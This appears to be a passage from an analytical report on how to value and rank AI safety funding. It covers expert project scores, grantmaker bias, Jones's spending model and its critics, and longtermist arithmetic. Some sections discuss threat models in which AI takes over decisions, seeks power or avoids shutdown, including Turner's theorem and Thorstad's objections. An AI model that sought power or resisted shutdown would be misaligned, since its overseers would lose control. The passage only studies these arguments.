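These are the scores before editing. The published top tens differ slightly because Gekker and colleagues merged three projects on sharing information and added others that had ranked eleventh. They also left auditing protocols out of the published cost-effectiveness list, although these had the second-highest score and are the only project in both columns above.

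The resource hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness even though its importance score, 8.8, is the lowest of the 20 projects with full scores in the appendix. Importance varies about fivefold among those projects, while the formula's denominator (importance divided by cost-effectiveness) ranges from about 4 for the hub to roughly 2,000 for hardware that protects running systems. The second ranking therefore mostly lists projects that are easy and that few people are working on.

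The importance scores also depend on a value weight. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording the experts had seen. As in the S-process, a project that a few evaluators rate very highly can therefore outrank one that most evaluators like. If ten experts all rate a project 4, it scores 10. If three rate it 5 and seven rate it 2, it scores 30, even though its average on the original scale is 2.9.

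With 14 experts, one person changing a rating from 4 to 5 adds 6.4 points. That is more than the gap between first and fifth place, so readers can infer very little from the order within the top five. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings, and that recruiting through professional networks may have biased the sample.

The "+ 1" in the formula is meant to capture counterfactual impact. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets a quarter of the credit. That quarter is an average share, and because returns usually diminish, the fourth group probably adds less, as a newcomer does in the microdoom model. The count also gives small and huge projects the same weight and omits work that companies and governments keep secret.

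Irregular's researchers co-designed the method, and the company sells audits and simulated attacks, which ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method could favour the companies involved. The experts provided the ratings, but an outside replication with a different panel would be more reassuring.

### Whether grantmakers undervalue advocacy

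Critics on the advocacy side of AI safety argue that the people making these judgements are too few and too similar in background. They count about three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance, and about four people with an academic outlook for every advocate on the funders' teams. Someone who has written papers can recognise a good one and may well know its author, but will find a lobbyist harder to assess.

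The critics doubt that experience corrects this. A malaria funder can learn from falling death rates which grants worked, but a funder trying to prevent a single catastrophe may never find out. They also say that no one on the AI safety teams of five major funders in 2025 had made grants at a conventional foundation. As a result, they argue, policy ideas accumulate with no one to draft the bills or win the votes. The critics have an interest in the question, since several funders had turned down their own group.

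Hiring more evaluators helps less if they share an outlook. When *N* people's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average judgement is as reliable as that of this many independent people:

***N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)**

If evaluators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, averaging twelve evaluators' judgements would be about as accurate as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and averaging sixty would only raise that to just under two. Adding one person with a different background can then improve the average more than adding dozens of similar evaluators.

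The same people do turn up repeatedly. Two of the seven evaluators confirmed for Lightcone Commons at its launch, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another runs both the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which are also putting money into the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists both Soares and Mowshowitz as recommenders. Mowshowitz expects new donors to hand money to bureaucratic regranting organisations that make correlated mistakes, and he thinks an S-process that is open to everyone and handles the logistics can reduce such problems. Donors can bring their own evaluators to Lightcone Commons, but that will make the errors less correlated only if they choose people from outside this group.

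Some of the evidence goes against the critics, because the evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round evidently did not dismiss advocacy as a category. Their largest recommendation, $1.62 million, was for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm. They also recommended $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that later shut down for lack of money.

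Coefficient may give less to advocacy for reasons other than preference. American lobbying groups get less favourable tax treatment than ordinary charities, which makes donors scarce. Coefficient also argues that the source of money matters more in politics than elsewhere, since a right-of-centre group gains from having visibly right-of-centre funders. That could justify leaving some advocacy to other donors. Advocacy's low share of Coefficient's money is therefore weak evidence about how much good advocacy does, and a poor guide for newer donors deciding how much to give to it.

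The grantmakers reply mainly by pointing to their record. Alexander Berger says that many of Coefficient's most important grantees did not look important at first. MATS, for example, began as a student side project with no permanent full-time staff. A grantmaker who scored applicants on staff and past results would probably have rejected it, while one using judgement could take the chance.

This is a fair argument for judgement, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about advocacy. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* presents nine groups of successes, covering benchmarks, data, technical research, policy research, scholarships and courses, but no advocacy campaigns. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and invites people considering the job to ask grantmakers privately. Outsiders therefore see only some of the successes, and not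 the failures or the rejected proposals that might have done better.

Coefficient admits that it was too slow to act on the view that more capable AI had raised the value of technical safety work. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes its own decisions, was already paying for some of that work, so having a more varied set of funders helped to limit the effect of Coefficient's delay.

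The critics want funders to publish how many points each criterion is worth, score every application and explain in writing whenever they overrule the score. They compare this with American homelessness services, where applicants could see in advance how many points each result would earn. One grantmaker objected that advocates would chase the points, for example by booking hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. The critics answer that funders can also score the quality of the meetings and can still use their judgement as a final check.

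Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that correct estimates are very difficult to make. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once thought it might help to compare advocacy, research and communications in microdooms per dollar, but later decided for this reason that best guesses would mostly have to do. Sempere also advised against scoring sheets. Critics of this view reply that a rough estimate is still worth making, and that funders who can't tell projects apart even to the nearest factor of ten have no good basis for choosing between them.

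Explicit numbers wouldn't necessarily help advocates, since the same grantmakers would choose the weights. The QARY model is entirely explicit, and it gives a lobbyist's work a value of zero.

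## Charles Jones's estimate of what a country should spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a whole country should spend, whereas grantmakers divide money already set aside. He starts with people alive today and values their lives as American government agencies do when they write safety rules.

### The value of a statistical life

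The value of a statistical life is the sum a government is willing to spend to prevent one expected death, not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $100 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies use values of about $10 million or more.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States, about $85,000. But the spending protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, so it can be spread over many years' income. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, close to the 5 per cent of GDP that Jones says could be justified. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the spending removes the whole risk.

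Jones draws a comparison with Covid-19, which by his figures killed about 0.3 per cent of the population. Americans cut back their economic activity in response, at a cost of nearly 4 per cent of GDP. If the risk from AI is at least as large, he argues, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

The comparison makes the numbers seem less outlandish, but it is weak evidence for any particular amount. Jones says there is little sense that 4 per cent was the right response to the pandemic. The pandemic was also short, and the deaths he counts happened despite the cutback, so they don't show how many deaths it prevented.

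### The model

To get from a ceiling to a recommended budget, Jones needs to say how well the spending works. His model has a typical person who gives up a share *s* of income each year until the danger arrives, and then either dies or lives on. The person chooses *s* to maximise

**u(c) + (1 − δ) × β × V**

Here u(c) is the benefit from what the person still consumes, δ is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts that later life by 1 per cent a year. Spending more lowers both c and δ.

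The link between spending and risk can be written as

**δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(*s* × T)]**

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀: risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ: share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ: share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| T: years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
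| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, spending the whole of one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The best plan in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. When Jones changes one input at a time, the optimal annual spending ranges from 5.9 to 23.2 per cent of GDP.

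He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges above. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of runs. It was zero in 33 per cent of runs, because the risk was small, spending did little to reduce it, or both. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, for example, Jones would recommend none.

Jones accounts for future generations by adding the value of their lives to V. In a modest version, he assumes one future population the size of today's and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises the baseline optimum to 29.5 per cent and the simulation average to 18.4 per cent. The share of simulation runs with no spending falls to 15 per cent.

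### Ten years of cost counted as one

These percentages are too high because the model understates how much people give up. Giving up 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs each person about $88,000, at the $56,000 of yearly consumption that Jones uses. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life, so they would be better off spending nothing.

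Jones's calculation uses inconsistent units. He measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but his equation for the best budget treats the whole ten-year period as one unit when it counts what the person gives up, so ten years of sacrifice count no more than one. This has the same effect as valuing each life at $100 million.

Counting every year's sacrifice, and leaving everything else alone, gives the right-hand column below.

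| Change from the baseline | Jones's optimum (share of GDP each year) | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
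| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% | 4.9% |

At the corrected baseline, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are also too high. Jones says his result holds even for people who care nothing about future generations, but with the costs counted in full, spending is justified at the baseline only if future people get some weight.

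In the corrected model, spending also becomes worthwhile if the starting risk is raised from 1 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. Optimal spending is about 8 per cent of GDP a year at a risk of 5 per cent, and returns to the original 15.8 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent. Jones calls his 1 per cent conservative and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

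In his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists several possible biases in forecasts like that survey's, including the framing of the questions. He also quotes a critic who thinks effective altruists shaped the survey.

Jones still says in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most cases. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The quoted claim is weaker and may well be true, but it needs a different argument about what the money would achieve.

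### A microdoom at two prices

The value of a statistical life also gives a price for a microdoom. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction saves 330 lives in expectation among 330 million Americans, and at $10 million each those are worth $3.3 billion. That is about 80 times the $40 million that the same cut is worth when we count everyone alive at a charity's cost per life saved. The larger figure comes from the smaller group of people:

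| Value of one life | Americans only | Everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (cost of saving a life through a charity) | $1.65 million | $40 million |
| $10 million (American government) | $3.3 billion | $80 billion |

The first row shows what it costs a donor to save a life elsewhere, and the second shows what people will pay for their own safety. A donor who can save a life for $5,000 has no reason to pay $10 million. A government that has decided to protect its own citizens can't do that by buying mosquito nets abroad, so the higher value makes more sense for its budget.

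Neither price shows that any programme works. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum discussion of Jones's paper, a commenter asked how much risk reduction he had assumed a dollar buys. That assumption is the parameter ξ, and Jones has no data for it. In his baseline, the first dollars reduce risk at a cost of over $5 billion per microdoom, about 5,000 times the cost implied by the model of AI safety careers with 3,000 people in the field.

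The career model therefore leads to a much smaller budget than Jones recommends. Its ideal workforce of 100,000 would cost about $600 billion at $6 million a career, or roughly 2 per cent of a single year's American GDP. The last person hired would remove risk at about $35 million per microdoom, far below $3.3 billion. The career model also rests on guesses, but if they are right, the United States should pay for the whole field even if it counts only Americans.

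### Cost-benefit analysis without longtermism

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations for a political reason. They think the usual longtermist argument implies that, if the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in existential risk. Voters would reject that, so a democratic government can't base its policy on the argument.

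Shulman and Thornley instead propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use. Their risk estimate starts from figures by the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next century, Ord gives a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of roughly 9 billion people. On these figures, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one during the next decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

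This matches Jones's starting risk, but it covers three dangers. Applying the same steps to AI alone gives about 0.6 per cent. The estimate also depends on assuming a constant risk, and Shulman and Thornley note that the worst danger from AI may be more than a decade away. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years would assign much more of Ord's 10 per cent to this decade.

The case is stronger than Jones's in one respect, because it concerns specific things a government could buy. For pandemics, these include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most threatening virus families, and safer laboratories. An official can estimate the cost and effect of each, which nobody can do for "mitigation" in general.

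Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. A government counting only living Americans should stop spending once averting a microdoom costs more than $3.3 billion, while a longtermist would keep spending, so the claim holds only if most of the achievable reduction costs less than that per microdoom. For projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade the public to pay.

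### How much risk to accept in exchange for growth

Jones takes it for granted that someone will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would want it built at all. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and define

**p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

where p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ that they begin well but can't be corrected when something goes wrong. If all four are 50 per cent, p(doom) is 19 per cent.

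The planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year with much faster growth under AI that may kill everyone at once. The answer depends above all on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. These are the largest risks the planner would accept for growth of 30 per cent a year, with a discount rate of 3 per cent:

| θ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
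|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(For θ = 1.5, the text of the April 2026 version has 0.0028 per cent, but its table has 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.)

The drop between θ = 1 and θ = 1.5 comes from the shape of the utility function. At θ = 1.5, the benefit of consumption can never exceed 2, however rich people become. Someone who consumes 100 times the subsistence level is already at 1.8, and a further hundredfold increase takes them only to 1.98. That gain is too small to justify much risk of death. At θ = 1, the same increase doubles the benefit, so a large gamble can look worthwhile.

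Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, consistent with most of the estimates of individual risk aversion they cite. They conclude that the world is spending far too little on safety, and that in some cases the planner would do better not to build the technology. In his slides, Lashkari instead infers a θ of 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income. In that range, the planner would accept very large risks. Growiec and Prettner admit that nobody knows whether a number estimated from individual choices also describes how humanity should treat its own extinction.

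Their comparison also leaves out longer lives as a possible benefit of AI. In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises his earlier paper on the same trade-off, in which AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year. Highly risk-averse people would accept an extinction risk of at most 2 per cent for the extra growth alone. If AI also halved death rates, they would accept about 25 per cent, because someone who might otherwise die of cancer cares about their total risk of death. That result concerns people alive now. Someone who cares about later generations would consider extinction much worse than many separate deaths.

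### Whose lives, and which country pays

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, reports that economists' estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half as high in Europe as in the United States. Europeans have lower incomes and so pay less for safety. This does little harm when the estimates are used for a national safety rule, but when a danger threatens everyone, adding up what each country would pay makes one American count as much as two Europeans, and people in poor countries count for even less. Valuing every life at $10 million would avoid this, but the total would no longer measure what people are willing to pay.

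Chevalier's main objection is that a country can't keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself. Suppose a programme costs $5 billion per microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk. The United States would turn it down because it values the benefit to its own people at $3.3 billion. So would the European Union, where valuing 450 million lives at $5 million each makes the same reduction worth $2.25 billion. Their combined benefit of $5.55 billion exceeds the cost, so together they should pay for it, but each would prefer the other to do so. Chevalier adds that if rich countries slow AI down, others may speed up to capture the profits.

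She compares Jones's valuation with what the United States spends on deflecting asteroids. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion of spending has cut the chance of an asteroid devastating the country by 12 in a million over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses after adjusting for the delay before the danger arrives. Part of the gap comes from treating a strike by a city-killing asteroid as though it killed every American. Counting only asteroids that could end civilisation raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still well below Jones's figure.

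Americans may value survival more than the low spending suggests. In a survey Chevalier cites, only 9 per cent thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. People may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or may not think of extinction as the sum of individual deaths, which is how Jones values it. Either way, Chevalier's comparison makes it hard to believe that a government would spend several per cent of GDP on a danger whose probability experts disagree about.

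### From a national budget to a ranking

Even if Jones's national budget were correct, a grantmaker couldn't use it to decide what to fund, because he treats all mitigation as one product with one level of effectiveness. His slides mention slowing down to invest in safety research, concentrating on narrower systems such as medical AI, and taxing the chips that AI runs on, but leave open which strategies work. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops. If so, people also lose benefits by waiting, and safety budgets don't include that loss.

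The value placed on a life can't determine how projects rank either, at least among those that protect the same people from the same danger. Raising it from $5,000 to $10 million makes every such project 2,000 times as valuable, so their order stays the same but more of them become worth funding. If averting a microdoom is worth $3.3 billion, a grant that averts one for $1 million and a grant that averts one for $1 billion are both worth funding, although the first does a thousand times as much good per dollar.

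## How long the future is assumed to last

Counting one future generation nearly doubled Jones's baseline budget. Longtermists count vastly more. Nick Bostrom's "conservative" case has a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. A microdoom would then save 10 billion lives in expectation, compared with 8,000 if only people alive now count. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill consider a shorter stay on Earth and two much larger futures in space:

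| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ |

In a ranking, these totals serve as V, the value of what survives. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. With their smallest total, that spending would save a billion lives in expectation, at $1 each. Even if the true chance were a thousand times smaller, each life would cost $1,000 to save, compared with $5,500 for mosquito nets.

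David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that such totals multiply the number of people a place could support by how long it could support them, without accounting for the chance that humanity dies out early. Longtermists themselves often put that chance at 15 to 20 per cent for this century alone.

### Why high risk doesn't raise the stakes

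Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count in full and that donors should maximise expected value. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each carries the same extinction risk *r*. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v* ÷ *r*

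At a risk of 20 per cent, that is five centuries' worth. Now suppose a grant cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of getting through by *f* × *r*, so it is worth

***f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v***

Cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20 per cent removes ten times as much danger as halving a risk of 2 per cent, but it saves a future a tenth as long. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only *v*.

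The higher the assumed risk per century, the less averting a microdoom is worth, because the future is expected to be shorter. With 10 billion lives a century, averting one is worth 50,000 lives if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 5 million if it is 0.2 per cent.

Assuming that civilisation grows in value restores the larger estimates only if the risk per century is also fairly low. Suppose the second century is worth 4*v*, the third 9*v*, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by 1 per cent is then worth about 5,000*v* if the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but 0.45*v* if it is 20 per cent. Assuming that a grant reduces risk permanently doesn't help much either. If every century is worth *v* and the risk is 20 per cent, cutting the risk in every century by a tenth is worth only 0.56*v*.

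### If the danger passes

The result changes if humanity is living through a time of perils, with high risk now and very low risk afterwards. Let the risk be *r* this century and *s* in every later one. Getting through this century is now worth *v* ÷ *s*, so the same grant is worth

***f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *s***

A grant that cuts a 20 per cent risk by 1 per cent is worth 0.01*v* if the risk stays at 20 per cent for ever. If the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after this century, the grant is worth 20*v*, or 2,000 times as much. Two donors who agree about today's risk and what the grant does can therefore differ by a factor of 2,000 on its value because they expect different levels of risk in later centuries.

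The danger also has to pass quickly. These are the values of the same grant when the perilous period lasts longer:

| Centuries at 20% risk, counting this one | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2*v* | 20*v* |
| 2 | 0.16*v* | 16*v* |
| 5 | 0.09*v* | 8.2*v* |
| 10 | 0.04*v* | 2.7*v* |
| 20 | 0.01*v* | 0.3*v* |
| 50 | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |

Humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty such centuries, so the grant would probably just postpone extinction.

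Thorstad sees little reason to expect a short time of perils. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves, and future technology will be more powerful. Toby Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that their accounts give little detail. Greater political unity, for example, might lead a country with 5 per cent of the world's people to care about everyone. It would then have twenty times as many people to protect, but that is far short of a 2,000-fold fall in risk.

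He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they move workers and research into safety. But consumption drives the risk in this model, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which pessimists dispute. Some safety research also creates danger, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

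Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A colony on Mars would be a poor defence against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils. This is a large omission for ranking AI safety. Anyone who expects AI powerful enough to take control from humanity has some reason to think that a friendly system of similar power could contain pathogens and prevent wars. High risk now is therefore easier to reconcile with low risk later if the current risk comes from AI than if it comes from, say, pandemics. A risk of 0.01 per cent for thousands of centuries is still a much stronger claim, because the system that polices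 everyone else would itself have to stay safe.

### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

*Three mistakes* mostly sets aside the time of perils and examines published estimates. The first mistake it identifies is describing risk over the whole future when people can affect only the risk near their own time. Bostrom values a cut in risk of one-millionth of a percentage point, a hundredth of a microdoom, at 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting the full billion years, risk would have to stay below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries, some 100,000 times lower than 20 per cent.

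The second mistake is to ignore every danger except the one a project addresses. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent. They assumed that Earth would have a population of 10 billion for a million years. If the biological risk is 2 per cent a century, their method gives a cost of 12.5 cents per year of life saved.

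Thorstad adds the other dangers, bringing the total risk to 20 per cent a century and raising the cost of saving a year of life to $50. He then assumes that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, which raises the cost to $250. He estimates that global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The total increase is 2,000-fold because humanity can now expect five more centuries, rather than the 10,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

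The third mistake is to assume that people will fill the available space. Birth rates are below replacement level in most developed countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity off. Raising birth rates could then be at least as important as preventing extinction.

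Population also matters in a much more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney finds that reducing extinction risk beats a near-term health programme if the risk stays below about 1.3 per cent a century. That limit falls to about 0.15 per cent when Thorstad assumes instead that settlers spend a thousand years filling each new home before they move on.

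A projection of birth rates over many centuries is fragile, as he acknowledges, and even a 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁴ future lives would bring the expected total to a trillion. His corrections are still large enough to matter for the $1 billion of AI spending, if it has the 1 in 100,000 chance that Greaves and MacAskill suggest:

| What survives if humanity gets through this century | Lives | Cost per life saved |
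|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8 billion | $12,500 |
| People alive now and 30 billion future births | 38 billion | $2,600 |
| 10 billion lives a century, constant 20% risk | 50 billion | $2,000 |
| 10 billion lives a century, constant 1% risk | 1 trillion | $100 |
| 10 billion lives a century, later risk of 0.01% | 100 trillion | $1 |

Nets, at $5,500 per life saved, are more cost-effective than the AI spending in the first row and less cost-effective in all the others. In the second and third rows, nets would come out ahead if the chance of averting a catastrophe were a third of what Greaves and MacAskill suggest, and nobody knows that chance to within a factor of three. In the last row, the chance would have to be 5,500 times smaller than they suggest. Thorstad's corrections therefore don't show that nets are better, but they make the answer depend again on the fraction of risk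 that the money removes, F, which hardly mattered when V was enormous.

### Whether a small credence is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that a donor need not find the time of perils likely. In the example above, a 1 per cent credence in a fall to 0.01 per cent contributes 0.2*v*, twenty times what the grant is worth under constant risk. A credence of 1 in 2,000 is enough to double the grant's value. To dismiss the large numbers, a critic has to show that a long, safe future is vanishingly unlikely.

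Uncertainty about a constant risk also raises the expected length of the future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, compares an annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, associated with the economist Nicholas Stern, with Yew-Kwang Ng's estimate, which is at least ten times lower. A risk of 0.1 per cent gives humanity 1,000 more years on average, and a tenth of that risk gives it 10,000. A donor who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years. A constant annual risk of about 0.018 per cent, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, would give the same average. The critique also quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

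In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) calls Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He says anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time, but nobody gives that scenario a 1 per cent probability just because it would matter so much. The time of perils also requires risk to be high now, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. He doesn't think it obvious that this combination of strong claims deserves a probability near 1 per cent, or even one in 100,000.

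He adds that each time longtermists use the gambit, the expected value falls, and they use it for the time of perils, for huge populations, and for disputed views in ethics and decision theory. In the example with a later risk of 0.01 per cent, a donor can rely on it only once. If the value of 20*v* depends on two independent claims, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true, it contributes 0.002*v*, which is less than the grant is worth under constant risk.

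With the Milky Way total, however, longtermists can accept such discounts far more often. That future holds 2 × 10²⁵ times as many lives as the constant-risk future of 50 billion, so it would still contribute twenty times as much after being multiplied by twelve independent probabilities of 1 per cent. Thorstad's warning about repetition is therefore effective against moderately large futures but much weaker against the largest ones, unless the donor also rejects fanaticism by refusing to let such tiny probabilities decide.

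Chappell replies that Thorstad treats his own starting assumptions as the default and demands extensive argument only from people who disagree. Chappell finds it overconfident to rule out space settlement within two thousand years, or to dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI might make the world much safer. He has a point about the burden of proof, but a donor needs some further reason to go from "not ruled out" to a probability of 1 per cent, and the ranking depends on that number.

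### Whether AI is likely to seek power

A shorter future lowers V, while *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) questions P, the probability of the catastrophe. Many arguments for existential risk from AI rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad agrees that power is useful. He writes that money is useful to him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. The argument works only if AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

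One reason to expect such systems is that training can instil the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that examples like this come from simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal of morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation without having the motives to act that way, and GPT-4o was far less capable than the systems people worry about.

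Thorstad's objection to a mathematical version of the argument is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among possible outcomes, the best policy keeps more options open. Shutdown closes off every option, so most of these shuffles favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. A sensible agent would presumably see that Dreamland is no better than shutdown, in which case we can predict little about what it will do by counting its options. Developers also don't choose an AI system's values by shuffling rewards at random.

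Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments for AI risk fall short, so AI may still be dangerous. But a donor who relied on those arguments should lower P. Suppose AI accounts for half of a constant 20 per cent risk. A grant that removes 1 per cent of the AI risk is worth 0.005*v*, as is a grant that removes 1 per cent of the other risk. If the donor lowers their estimate of the AI risk from ten percentage points to one, the AI grant's value falls to 0.0009*v*, while the other grant's value rises to 0.009*v* because the future it protects is now longer. Thorstad thinks such doubts may make work on poverty, health and climate change more attractive. By this arithmetic, they also strengthen the case for work on pandemics.

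### A future with no expected value

Thorstad and Chappell disagree about how large the future's expected value is. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the future may not have an expected value.

An expected value can fail to exist even when every possible outcome is finite. In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses sets the prize or penalty. The amounts grow so that the probability-weighted outcomes are 1, −1/2, +1/3, −1/4 and so on. Their sum approaches 0.69 if we add them in that order, but 0.35 if we take two losses after each gain, and other orders can give any total. There is no reason to prefer one order over the others, so the game has no expected value.

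Wilkinson's main argument is that the distant future may behave similarly. Life might spread to many places, which the expansion of the universe would eventually pull too far apart for any disaster to travel between them. Each settlement might die out, but it would be at least as likely to found another. Total extinction would then require a separate disaster in every settlement, which becomes less likely as settlements multiply.

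Wilkinson analyses a simplified version, which he calls the Aquila game, in which a future 100 times as large is only about a tenth as likely. Larger futures therefore contribute more to the total. Lives in these settlements might be good or bad on average, so the total has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, which makes it undefined.

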